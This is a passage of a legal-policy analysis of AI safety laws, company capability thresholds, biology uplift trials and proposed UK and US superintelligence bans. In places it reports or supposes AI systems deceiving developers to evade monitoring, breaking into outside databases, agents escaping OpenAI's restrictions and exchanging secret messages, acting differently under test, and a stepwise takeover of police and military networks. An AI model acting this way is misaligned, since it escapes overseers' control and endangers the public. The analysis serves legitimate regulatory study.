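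SB 53 separately defines the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. Theft of a model's weights, its trained parameters, counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A developer would therefore not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied a frontier model if no one was hurt. Deception counts even without an injury if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

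*Trust but Verify* notes that since SB 53 passed, models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Under the law's definition, a developer would have to report such a break-in only if it hurt someone, caused catastrophic losses or involved this kind of deception. Many serious near misses would go unreported, even though reports of them would provide the kind of evidence the law is meant to produce.

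### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act with a different threshold for harm. CCIA, a technology trade association, says this version used the term "critical harm", which required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Lawmakers then replaced much of the text with language from California's law.

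The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* now define catastrophic risk the same way as SB 53, including the three kinds of conduct and the exclusions. They also use the same compute and revenue thresholds. The states differ mainly in how they enforce the duties.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
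|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Statement of who owns the company | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Agency in charge | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

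Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's comparison, concludes that the three states have in effect created a national standard, since developers will offer their models in all of them. Illinois's law and California's SB 53 both require a channel for anonymous internal complaints, with monthly updates to the employee, although the comparison presents the Illinois channel as going beyond California's approach.

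New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, while California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. A vague paragraph about biological weapons might meet California's requirement but not New York's. The New York office can also add reporting requirements by regulation.

The biggest addition is the Illinois audit, in which an outside firm with no financial interest in the developer must examine unredacted documents and describe any material departures from the law's requirements. But the auditor checks compliance, and the law lets the developer choose its own thresholds. If a developer's framework treated a model as dangerous only once it could design a new pathogen without human help, the auditor could confirm that the developer had tested for this, but the law does not clearly give the auditor power to require a lower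 threshold.

### The thresholds companies use

The detailed definitions of dangerous abilities are in company documents: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each describes levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards, such as tighter security for the model's weights or filters that block dangerous requests. All three companies published versions in 2025 with thresholds for biology and AI research.

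| Document | A biological threshold | An AI-research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Significantly helping people "with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use such weapons | "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | An effect like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" |
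| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Giving "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", which adds to expected harm on a severe scale | "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on improving AI, at a similar cost |

The biological thresholds look alike but require different evidence. In OpenAI's threshold, "counterfactual" means compared with what the novice could have done with the tools available in 2021, so the baseline doesn't rise as AI-written advice spreads online. SB 53 has a similar effect because it excludes only information that people can find from a source other than a foundation model.

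Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm, so it also requires an estimate of how many people would attempt an attack, which tests of the model cannot provide. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000. If five people try, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.0005 to 0.0025, and if 500 people try, it rises from 0.05 to 0.25.

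The AI-research thresholds describe different levels of ability. A model would meet OpenAI's by serving as a good assistant to every researcher, even if it replaced none of them. Anthropic's required a model that could replace a junior researcher. Google DeepMind's requires one that could replace a whole team, although its framework has a separate threshold for a large acceleration of AI progress. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold well before another's. Another difficulty is that a junior researcher's job changes as researchers hand work to AI. OpenAI reduces this problem by using the way its researchers worked in 2024 as a baseline.

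### Who decides, and how the wording changes

Each company decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides, while Google DeepMind uses internal review councils. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but gives the assessors no power to declare that a model has crossed a threshold.

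Companies sometimes apply safeguards without determining that a model has a dangerous ability. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the biological threshold. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. This is a sensible way to treat an uncertain danger, but it means that a model may have safeguards even if it can't help someone make a weapon.

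The companies have also changed their lists. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a category of catastrophic risk. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion and left it to other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which is much the same danger.

Companies also change their thresholds for a single danger. Google DeepMind's 2024 biological threshold concerned non-experts who could develop known biological threats. In February 2025 the company changed the wording to a "low-resourced actor" and an increased ability to cause mass casualties, and in September it extended the threshold to actors with medium resources. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now sets a lower threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. For its research threshold, it used to compare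 models with an entry-level employee and now compares them with large teams of top researchers.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification, but the developer does not need the state's permission to make the change. A company could therefore raise a threshold shortly before its next model reached it, and would not face the penalty for breaking its own framework as long as it published the change and followed the new text.

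### Measuring help with biology

The most direct way to test a biological threshold is to give some novices an AI model and see whether they do better in a laboratory than others without one. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people either to use AI models from mid-2025 or to rely on the internet alone. The tasks were a harmless stand-in for the laboratory work of producing a virus.

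Both groups were close to complete beginners. They averaged 4.3 and 4.6 on a laboratory experience scale from 0 to 30, and both averaged 0.4 out of 6 for work with cell cultures. The result may therefore not apply to the science graduates in Anthropic's 2025 wording.

AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four people in the AI group (about 5%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (nearly 7%). With numbers this small, the trial had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting even a doubling of the completion rate. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. In a further analysis, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

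*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger effect on biology tasks done at a computer. Novices with AI models answered over 17% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% for those with only internet access. The paper describes the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that is a ratio of odds. Its accuracy was about three and a half times as high. On one coding task, the average score was 0.778 with AI and 0.167 without. The AI group scored lower only on long written answers about virology, and the difference was slight.

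The studies' results probably differ largely because the tasks differ. A model can supply an answer or a piece of code, but in a laboratory a beginner still has to handle the liquids, keep the cells alive and notice when something has gone wrong. Company thresholds mostly concern making a weapon, so the laboratory trial is the more relevant test. Computer tests are far cheaper and quicker, but regulators who relied on them alone could badly overestimate how much a model helps a beginner.

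The laboratory trial also came too late to guide decisions about the models it tested. It used models from mid-2025 and appeared in February 2026, after companies had released better ones. A law requiring a new trial of this kind before every release would delay each one by months.

In 2026, Anthropic applied its thresholds without waiting for such a trial. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report published with the model in September, treats the model as having reached the lower threshold, for known weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one, for novel weapons. Nobody can safely test the higher threshold by having experts build a new weapon with the model's help, so the evidence has to be indirect, such as how well the model answers experts' questions and performs related but harmless tasks. The commentator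 Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgment but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. A model may also behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested.

Even setting aside the age of the models, the trial's result doesn't contradict Anthropic's caution about the lower threshold, because the trial was too small to exclude a large effect. For the same reason, the result would not have exempted the mid-2025 models from a law that covered every model unless its developer could rule out substantial help to novices. But it also would not have brought them under a law that covered only models a regulator had shown to give such help. A definition based on dangerous abilities therefore has to specify who must prove what, and how strong the proof must be. SB 53 leaves this to each company when it defines its thresholds.

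### Dangers missing from the list

The main objection to listing dangerous abilities is that the list will miss dangers nobody thought to include. SB 53 has gaps even for familiar technologies. For example, if someone told an unsupervised AI system to burn down a warehouse district with drones, the damage could exceed $1 billion without hurting anyone. Arson is not on the law's list of crimes, the attack is not obviously a cyberattack, and the system would not have evaded its user's control.

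Automated AI research is a more important omission. All three companies have a threshold for it, but the state laws do not name it as a source of catastrophic risk. The laws require large developers to assess the risks of using their own frontier models internally, but only those that meet the definition of catastrophic risk. A model that helped build a much more capable successor might not cause any single incident itself, but the successor could cause harm later. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California will still need to respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research and set off very rapid progress.

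Defenders of these definitions can reply that a list is easy to extend. Companies can do it in weeks, as Google DeepMind did with manipulation, but statutes take longer to change. In California, New York and Illinois, adding a danger to the definition would take a new law. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend yearly updates to the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this duty does not include "catastrophic risk". The annual reports in New York and Illinois can recommend changes to any part of the law, including the list of dangers, but the first are due in 2028 and 2029.

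Drafters can make a list more flexible from the start. Executive Order 14110 introduced its list with "such as by", so the named abilities were examples, and an official could have added another without new legislation. SB 53 requires the model to do "any of the following", so only the abilities it lists count.

An open list, like other loose wording, suits a reporting duty better than a criminal ban. Legislators could also keep California's thresholds for deaths and damage and remove the three kinds of conduct. The definition would then cover the warehouse fire and many unforeseen dangers, but developers would have to look for every way their models could cause a disaster, with much less guidance about where to start.

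## Definitions by threat to the state

A list of dangerous abilities can leave out one that nobody foresaw. Some drafters avoid this by asking whether a system could overpower the state by any means. ControlAI has worked with Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, on two definitions of this kind.

Under the "kill switch" amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a system counts as superintelligence only if it can compromise national security autonomously, escape human oversight and upend international stability. The amendment would let a minister order UK data centers to shut down, as a last resort, during "AI security and operational emergencies". More than ten MPs from several parties support it, according to ControlAI.

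Requiring all three makes some sense for such a drastic power. Data centers also store hospital records and process bank payments, so a minister who shut one down by mistake could cause an emergency. But the word "autonomously" excludes a system that needs a hacker's guidance at every step, even if the attack does just as much damage.

The definition may not limit the power much in practice. Sobel told The Telegraph that coordinated cyberattacks on infrastructure were a serious threat in their own right, so a minister could perhaps use the power in an emergency that involved no superintelligence. Geography limits the power more firmly. A dangerous system running on servers in Ireland could meet the whole definition, but the minister would be unable to switch it off.

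### Section 3 of the British bill

Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on September 8, 2026. ControlAI wrote the draft with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. An MP can introduce a bill of this kind with little more than a title, and the full text often comes later.

A law firm's report on the introduction, Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, quotes a definition that matches the published draft almost word for word, but has "capability" where the draft has "capabilities". The difference should have no legal effect, because the Interpretation Act 1978 generally treats singular and plural alike. The quotation stops before the draft's list of authorities.

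Section 3 of ControlAI's draft covers an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom". The damage must arise "because of its capabilities to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain authorities as they carry out their functions. The draft counts any system as AI if it can adapt its behavior in ways its developers did not fully specify, so almost all the limits on what the definition covers come from the quoted words.

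The word "can" means the test is what a system is able to do, whatever it has done so far. The draft sets no minimum probability of success. If a system would succeed in disabling police computers once in a thousand attempts, a prosecutor could argue that it can disable them, and a defense lawyer could argue that for practical purposes it can't. What a system can do also depends on what it has access to. A model on an isolated computer can't reach a police network, while an identical copy with internet access and a bank account might. The draft doesn't specify which of the two a court should assess.

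The draft also does not define "serious damage". The term would surely cover losing command of the armed forces and exclude losing a police force's email for ten minutes, but a court would have no guidance on the cases in between.

The words "because of" narrow the definition considerably. Suppose a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen that would kill 100,000 people. That would seriously damage national security, but the damage would come from the disease. To bring the model under section 3, a prosecutor would have to argue that it causes the damage by helping the novice "circumvent" the police. That reading is strained, because every undetected criminal circumvents the police. A trading system that could collapse the pound would probably fall outside the definition for the same reason.

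The five verbs differ greatly in strength. A system that neutralizes the army, or renders it ineffective, stops it from working. One that displaces the government takes its place, and one that subverts an authority weakens it from within, perhaps by blackmailing officials. Circumventing an authority only means getting around it, which is much easier. A drafter who wanted to cover only systems that could defeat the state would delete "circumvent", but the word is worth keeping because a system that could hide copies of itself where the police would not find them might be impossible to stop, even if it could never win a fight.

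The authorities are the armed forces, the UK government, the intelligence services and the police forces. Because the draft joins them with "and", a defendant could argue that a system has to be able to overcome all four. The more natural reading is that the list describes a group and overcoming any member is enough. Even then, it is unclear whether a system that could paralyze one small police force, out of more than 40 in the UK, would qualify.

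The list does not include Parliament, the courts, or the companies that run the electricity grid and the telephone network. A system that could forge court judgments so well that nobody could rely on a real one would fall under section 3 only if the forgeries stopped the police or the government from doing their work.

That would often follow. A system that could black out the country for a month would soon leave the police ineffective. MI5, the domestic intelligence service, has a legal duty to protect parliamentary democracy, so a prosecutor could describe a system that secretly corrupted Parliament as one that got around the intelligence services. These arguments are reasonable but indirect, and a longer list would make them unnecessary.

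The omissions are odd given Sobel's speech introducing the bill. Pinsent Masons quotes Sobel's warning that superintelligent AI would be "capable of seizing control of our critical infrastructure and running sophisticated influence operations". Sobel also described it as able to improve itself, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. Section 3 mentions none of these abilities. A system that its developer couldn't turn off would meet the definition only if it could also defeat or get around officials who tried to turn it off.

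*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes a breach at OpenAI that emerged in July 2026. It says that more than 1,000 AI agents found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. The agents had escaped their developer's control, at least for a time, but Section 3 would not cover them on that ground alone, because OpenAI is not one of the four authorities.

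Section 3 would also ban a perfectly obedient system if it had the power to disable the armed forces, and the developer's good intentions would be no defense. The ban binds the Crown, so it would apply to the government's own laboratories. That could cause trouble for the Ministry of Defence, since a program able to disable a hostile country's military networks could probably disable British ones too.

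### The two halves of the Sanders-Casar definition

The American bill (S. 5493 in the Senate) is mainly about a threat to humanity, but that threat is only one of two ways to meet its definition. The wording changed between the bill's announcement on September 3 and its introduction on September 23. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the introduced version in more detail than most press accounts.

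| Text | Comparison with people | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors' summary, September 3 | "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks" | Could disempower humanity, for example by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" |
| Press release, September 3 | "surpass human intelligence" | "the capacity to overthrow human governments" |
| Introduced bill, as Stan describes it | Beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks | Able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

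The sponsors' two documents of September 3 differ on whether equaling people is enough. The introduced version requires a system to surpass them, as Cappelletti also reports, and its "most" is stricter than the summary's "a broad range". If a regulator divided mental work into ten domains, a system that equaled people in four of them might meet the summary's wording, but it would have to surpass them in at least six to meet the introduced version's.

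The threat half of the definition changed too. In the summary, overthrowing or undermining the US government counts as disempowering humanity, although more than 95% of people live elsewhere. "Undermining" is also a low threshold, since a successful disinformation campaign undermines a government. Press accounts of the introduced bill do not mention the government. If the bill omits that phrase, a system that could bring down the US government but threaten nobody else might no longer meet this half of the definition.

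Because "or" joins the two halves of the definition, a prosecutor has to prove only the easier one. Suppose a regulator examines 20 systems. Eight beat people in most domains, and three could disempower humanity, including two of those eight. The ban covers nine systems, six of them only because they beat people in most domains. If the definition used "and" instead, the ban would cover two.

In this example, the threat half of the definition adds only one specialized system, which is dangerous without being generally intelligent. The comparison with people covers the rest. The sponsors talk mostly about humanity losing control, but the wording about disempowerment would do little to determine the ban's scope. One argument for including the comparison is that testers can at least measure how well a system does mental work, whereas nobody may know that it could overpower humanity until it tries.

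The comparison with people closely resembles the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which also requires autonomy and self-modification. The Sanders-Casar version drops those two requirements and makes the comparison sufficient. Cavello and colleagues criticize drafters of other AI laws for the same kind of selective borrowing.

A definition that compares AI with human ability can be criticized for covering AI already in use, and the summary's wording is especially open to this criticism. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that on the day the sponsors announced the bill, OpenAI's president suggested that GPT-6 Astra might count as AGI. Under the summary's wording, a prosecutor could have quoted that remark as evidence that the model matched people. That argument is harder to make under the bill's wording as introduced, because matching people is no longer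 enough.

Reason bases its claim that the bill would outlaw today's AI on the separate list of precursor traits, so raising the level of ability in the first half does not answer that claim. In September, before Reason's article appeared, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and said he looked forward to "medical breakthroughs" from the technology, according to Roll Call. His statement about the pause is true of the temporary one, which Stan reports would cover systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, but it doesn't settle whether the permanent ban would cover the leading chatbots.

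The sponsors may want the definition to cover some of today's models. In the press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Casar describes existing models as "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled" and calls for an immediate ban on systems too powerful to control. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call in a statement that "a more measured approach is necessary".

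### From intellect to power

Early definitions of superintelligence were based on intellect. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, used a similar definition and had a separate term for power, "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough for a project to achieve complete world domination. Bostrom thought a superintelligent system might gain this advantage, depending on how quickly it developed and how close its rivals were. ControlAI's draft instead defines superintelligence by a national version of that advantage.

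*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that one country's superintelligence project threatens every rival. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time ran the data company Scale AI. If the project succeeds, its owner may be able to dominate the others militarily. If the owner loses control of the system, the others may suffer too. Either way, a rival has reason to stop the project early by spying on it, sabotaging it with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, attacking its data centers.

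"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The standoff depends on each government believing that the others would sabotage any attempt to get far ahead.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang still define superintelligence by intellect, as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". They conclude that such AI threatens states, but someone who doubts this can agree on which systems they mean. The British wording in Section 3 makes the threat part of the definition, so a person who believes that no AI could ever defeat the British state has to conclude that superintelligence can't exist, however clever machines become.

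The two texts also differ over which state is threatened. *Superintelligence Strategy* is largely about what a system could do to its owner's rivals, while section 3 is about what it could do to Britain. A British system aimed only at foreign governments would alarm those governments most, but it would meet section 3 only because a system able to defeat another country's forces could presumably defeat Britain's.

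### The case for naming the threat

Supporters of a threat-based definition can argue that a law should state the harm lawmakers want to prevent. A compute threshold works only if the number of operations remains a good guide to danger, and Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models gives reason to doubt that it does. Most people would also readily agree that a machine able to defeat the army is dangerous. These arguments support stating the threat somewhere in the law, perhaps in a section on its purpose, but they don't show that the same words should be used to decide who goes to prison.

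Another argument for a ban, when other harms lead only to reports and fines, is that governments could not deal with this one afterwards. Governments let companies sell most risky products, and if something goes wrong, the police seize the product, a court punishes the maker and ministers tighten the rules. None of this works against a system that can defeat the police and the government. This is the most persuasive part of the case because it gives a reason for drawing the line at the power of the state, while SB 53's thresholds for casualties and damage are comparatively arbitrary.

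Section 3 also has the advantage of not depending on how a system works or how much computing went into it. A more efficient algorithm can't take a system outside the definition, and the definition wouldn't need amending to cover a completely new design. In this respect it is more stable than any compute threshold.

But what meets the definition depends on the state's own defenses. If the police repair a weakness in their networks, a program that could have paralyzed them may no longer count as superintelligence. An ordinary commercial product could become illegal because the government cut its cybersecurity budget. Both can happen without the developer changing anything or even finding out, since governments keep their weaknesses secret.

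This causes particular trouble for a treaty. The draft would make it an offense to build superintelligence only where the work has a substantial connection to the UK, so a laboratory in California could build a system that meets section 3 without anyone committing an offense. The draft therefore also requires the government to seek a worldwide ban. But its definition protects only the UK, and other countries would want protection for their own authorities. If a treaty covered any system that could overcome the forces of any member, the weakest member would set the limit for everyone, and some countries, such as Costa Rica and Iceland, have no standing army.

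The last argument for section 3 is that it fits existing national-security law. Britain has procedures for handling secret evidence and agencies that assess threats, and its criminal law already uses similar wording. Under section 3ZA of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person who causes or risks serious damage to national security by tampering with a computer can go to prison for life.

The Computer Misuse Act is only loosely comparable to section 3. It punishes something a person did to a computer, so a court can examine the conduct and its effects. Section 3 concerns what a machine could do, and the machine may have done nothing. British judges have also tended to defer to ministers on national security, most famously in *Rehman*, a deportation case that the House of Lords decided in 2001. In a criminal trial, however, the prosecution would have to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt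 that the system could do what section 3 describes.

### Outcome and capacity

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes proposals to ban any AI that "could lead to human extinction". Its author, a lawyer, argues that regulation has to act before the harm occurs, but a rule that defines the banned AI by its outcome can't apply until afterwards, when nobody would be left to enforce it.

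The post also responds to the objection that courts handle vague definitions all the time. A court that confuses murder with manslaughter makes a tragic mistake, but society survives it. An AI ban may not allow for such mistakes. The post compares a vague ban to tax law, where large companies stay just inside the rules and still achieve perhaps 80% of what the law was supposed to prevent.

This objection is decisive against a definition by outcome, such as "an AI system that has overthrown a government", but both bills define systems by capacity. Section 3 covers a system that "can" cause the damage, and the American bill covers one with sufficient capabilities to carry it out. Even the phrase criticized in the post contains the word "could". A definition by capacity applies as soon as a system is capable of the damage, so in principle the police could act while the system was still in the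 laboratory.

British firearms law contains a working definition by capacity. The Firearms Act 1968 restricts "lethal" barrelled weapons, and a weapon can be classed as lethal without having injured anyone. For decades the Act gave no measurement for lethality, so courts had to rely on expert evidence. Since 2017 a barrelled weapon has counted as lethal if it can fire a missile with more than one joule of energy at the muzzle, which a technician can measure in a laboratory.

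The one-joule rule works because experts know roughly how much energy a pellet needs to cause a serious wound. Nobody knows of a comparable quantity for a system that could overpower a government. The objection therefore still holds in a weaker form, because a definition by capacity can cover a system before it causes a catastrophe, but the catastrophe may be the only conclusive evidence that the system met the definition.

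The author proposes forbidding specific abilities that make a catastrophe possible, with thresholds as exact as those in nuclear treaties. Illustrative examples include an AI's ability to copy itself without help, gather resources on a large scale and deceive systematically. The author warns that if nobody defines these abilities and thresholds, legislators will choose whatever is easiest to measure, probably compute.

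The post also predicted that a ban on AGI would resemble the EU's AI Act, with fines that companies could treat as a cost of doing business. That prediction has proved less accurate, because both bills include long prison sentences. Under ControlAI's draft, a company could also be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover or £18 million, whichever is greater, and a court would normally have to order the model destroyed.

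The post also calls for strict liability, meaning liability without proof of intent or carelessness, but ControlAI's draft requires proof that a developer built superintelligence intentionally or recklessly, or that a person deployed it "intentionally". If "intentionally" means the person must know what the system is, a company that released superintelligence honestly believing it was harmless would not commit the deployment offense. Such mistakes would be common because the definition is so hard to apply.

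### Testing whether a system could overpower the state

Under the draft, government inspectors could demand access to any AI system at a company they were inspecting, and could operate and test it. They could keep the company from watching the test and from learning its contents or detailed results. This is sensible because a developer who knew the questions could train the system to get them wrong. The draft does not describe a test for the power in section 3.

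A full test is out of the question, since testers can't let a system try to disable the real armed forces. They could test the separate steps of a takeover on copies of real networks and with volunteers in place of officials. Suppose a takeover needs five steps, and tests give the system these chances of success:

| Step | Chance of success in tests |
|---|---|
| Copy itself to outside computers | 90% |
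| Get enough money | 80% |
| Break into police networks | 50% |
| Cut off military communications | 20% |
| Keep the government from recovering | 50% |

If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 3.6%. But the steps may well affect one another. If the ability that gets the system through the hardest step also gets it through the others, the overall chance could be as high as 20%. If the break-in at the police alerts everyone else, the chance could be close to zero. Testing each step separately can't show which of these cases applies. Even if it could, section 3 doesn't specify whether a system with a 3.6% chance of completing all five steps "can" do so.

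The copied networks would also contain only the weaknesses that the testers knew about, and a very capable system might defeat the real networks by finding others. Failure to defeat the copies would therefore be little proof that a system is not a threat. The test would be more informative if the system easily defeated a faithful copy of the police network, because it would then be a plausible threat to the real one.

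Testing is itself dangerous, because a system strong enough to meet the definition may be strong enough to escape from the test. The OpenAI agents broke out of their company's restrictions, and they were presumably much weaker than any system section 3 is meant to cover. Testing is safest while the system is still too weak to qualify, but testers then have to forecast what it will be able to do after more training.

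Developers would have the hardest task, because they have to decide what to build before any inspection, without knowing how well the army and the intelligence services can defend themselves. A company could know everything about its own model and still be unable to tell whether the model was illegal. The government could publish an account of its defenses, but hostile states would read it too.

The drafters seem to have recognized the problem, because the draft's emergency power does not depend on section 3. A minister could order a company to stop an activity if one of several listed skills, such as hacking, had reached or was approaching a level that posed "a material risk to the security of the United Kingdom". The minister would need only to reasonably believe this. The order could last up to six months and be renewed, even if the company had broken no law. This test is far easier to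 apply in a crisis than the definition in the kill-switch amendment, because it requires a judgment about one skill and one country.

### The British government's position

The UK government will not support Sobel's bill, but it is "exploring" targeted action and has not ruled out narrower measures on national-security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Without government support, the bill is unlikely to become law. Pinsent Masons says bills from individual MPs very rarely do, partly because Parliament gives them so little time.

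In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked the UK government what powers it was considering over superintelligent AI that endangered national security. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI and superintelligence, but that the possibility of their development "must be taken seriously". She also pointed to existing rules that apply to AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

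Sobel argues in PoliticsHome that the government should now treat superintelligence as a national-security priority and make AI safety part of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. More than 125 parliamentarians have joined a ControlAI campaign that describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. They can agree on that description without agreeing on section 3. A government that wanted to act on the description could start with the skills in the emergency power, which officials can already test.

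## Banning the steps that lead to superintelligence

Once a company has built a system that can defeat the police and the army, nobody can enforce a law against building it. The British and American bills therefore both restrict "precursors" to such a system as well. Criminal law often bans preparation in the same way. In England, a person who leaves home carrying tools for a burglary commits an offense even without breaking into anything. Jurors know what a burglary is and which tools people use for one, but nobody has built a superintelligence, so the drafters had to guess which of today's machines, abilities and research projects lead to it.

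Section 3 of the British draft defines superintelligence by its threat to the state, without mentioning compute or any particular ability. The sections on precursors do mention them, so in practice the draft would regulate companies through the hardware they use and the results of ability tests.

### Resources, skills and accelerants

ControlAI's draft has three kinds of precursor. The first is a resource, meaning a measurable, essential input to a process that helps develop superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have to list compute as a resource and could add others. "Compute" here means the capacity of hardware built mainly for AI work, not the number of operations used to train a model.

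Under the draft, the Home Secretary would designate suppliers, starting with the largest, rather than set a limit on this capacity. Designated suppliers would have to record their customers, how much compute each one gets and, as far as they know, what it is for. Any supplier, designated or not, would also have to report a suspicion that a customer was using compute to break the law, much as banks report suspected money laundering. These rules would show the government where large training runs could take place, without writing a number into the law that would soon go out of date.

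The second kind of precursor is a skill whose growth is a reasonable sign that a system is getting close to superintelligence. The draft gives an initial list of four.

| Skill | What the system can do independently | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Gain unauthorized access to computers or networks | Defenders need the same skill to find weaknesses |
| Manipulation | Persuade or deceive people into doing serious harm, or into acting against public safety, public health or national security | Testers can't ethically try this on real people |
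| Acquiring money | Get enough money, credit or income to pay for equipment, services or staff | A few pounds will pay for some computing time |
| High-risk technology | Design, make, alter or obtain weapons and other technology that puts the public or national security at substantial risk | The examples include vehicles "capable of causing physical harm", which describes any car |

A system has one of these skills "independently" if people play no meaningful part in directing it. If a model plans a break-in and a person types the commands it dictates, the model still counts as independent. A model that doubles a skilled hacker's output doesn't count as independent if the hacker really directs each important step.

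The third kind is an "accelerant", a research goal that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The only one on the initial list is automated AI research, in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work of designing experiments, training models, producing training data or designing AI chips. To count, the systems must also have "material autonomy", meaning that they at least materially influence the aims or methods of the research, and that no person specified or approved those aims and methods before each important stage.

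A company could probably stay within the law by having a manager approve each stage. Suppose an AI system proposes 50 experiments every morning, and the manager spends two minutes on the list before approving it. Even this might be enough, because the draft disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement for skills but has no such rule for accelerants. This matters because intentionally pursuing automated AI research carries a maximum penalty of life in prison, the same as building superintelligence.

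### A hacking test under the British draft

Suppose a company in London trains a general model to write better software. The previous version could break into 30 of 100 test networks without human direction, and the new one can break into 45. The company did not intend this increase, but a model that understands programs better is also better at finding their flaws.

A prosecutor would first have to show by measurement that the model's skill at cyberattack had improved, and then that the improvement was "material". Under section 13, an improvement is material if someone with expertise in evaluating AI would consider it "a meaningful increase" in the system's capacity. The government could prescribe tests and thresholds as evidence, but they would not be conclusive. One expert could testify that the model's success rate had risen by half, and another could reply that the model had learned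 only one new technique, because all 15 additional networks had the same old flaw.

Section 13, on the precautions that developers must take, defines "material" only for that section. The offense of recklessly developing superintelligence uses the word without defining it. A judge would probably apply Section 13's definition but would not have to.

The draft also sets no baseline for judging a material improvement. If the company releases an update every week, and each can break into one more network than the last, perhaps no single update is a material improvement, although fifteen together are. A start-up has no earlier model for comparison. If its first model hacked no better than products already on sale, a court would have to decide whether it counted as an improvement.

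If the improvement is material, the draft presumes a substantial risk that the company's work could develop or facilitate superintelligence. The prosecutor therefore doesn't have to prove how close a model that breaks into 45 test networks is to overpowering the British state, which is the hardest question in the case. The company may also be barred from disputing the risk. The draft separately presumes that a developer who ignored the required precautions was reckless, but only "in the absence of evidence to the contrary". The presumption of substantial risk has no such exception, and a court could conclude that the omission was deliberate.

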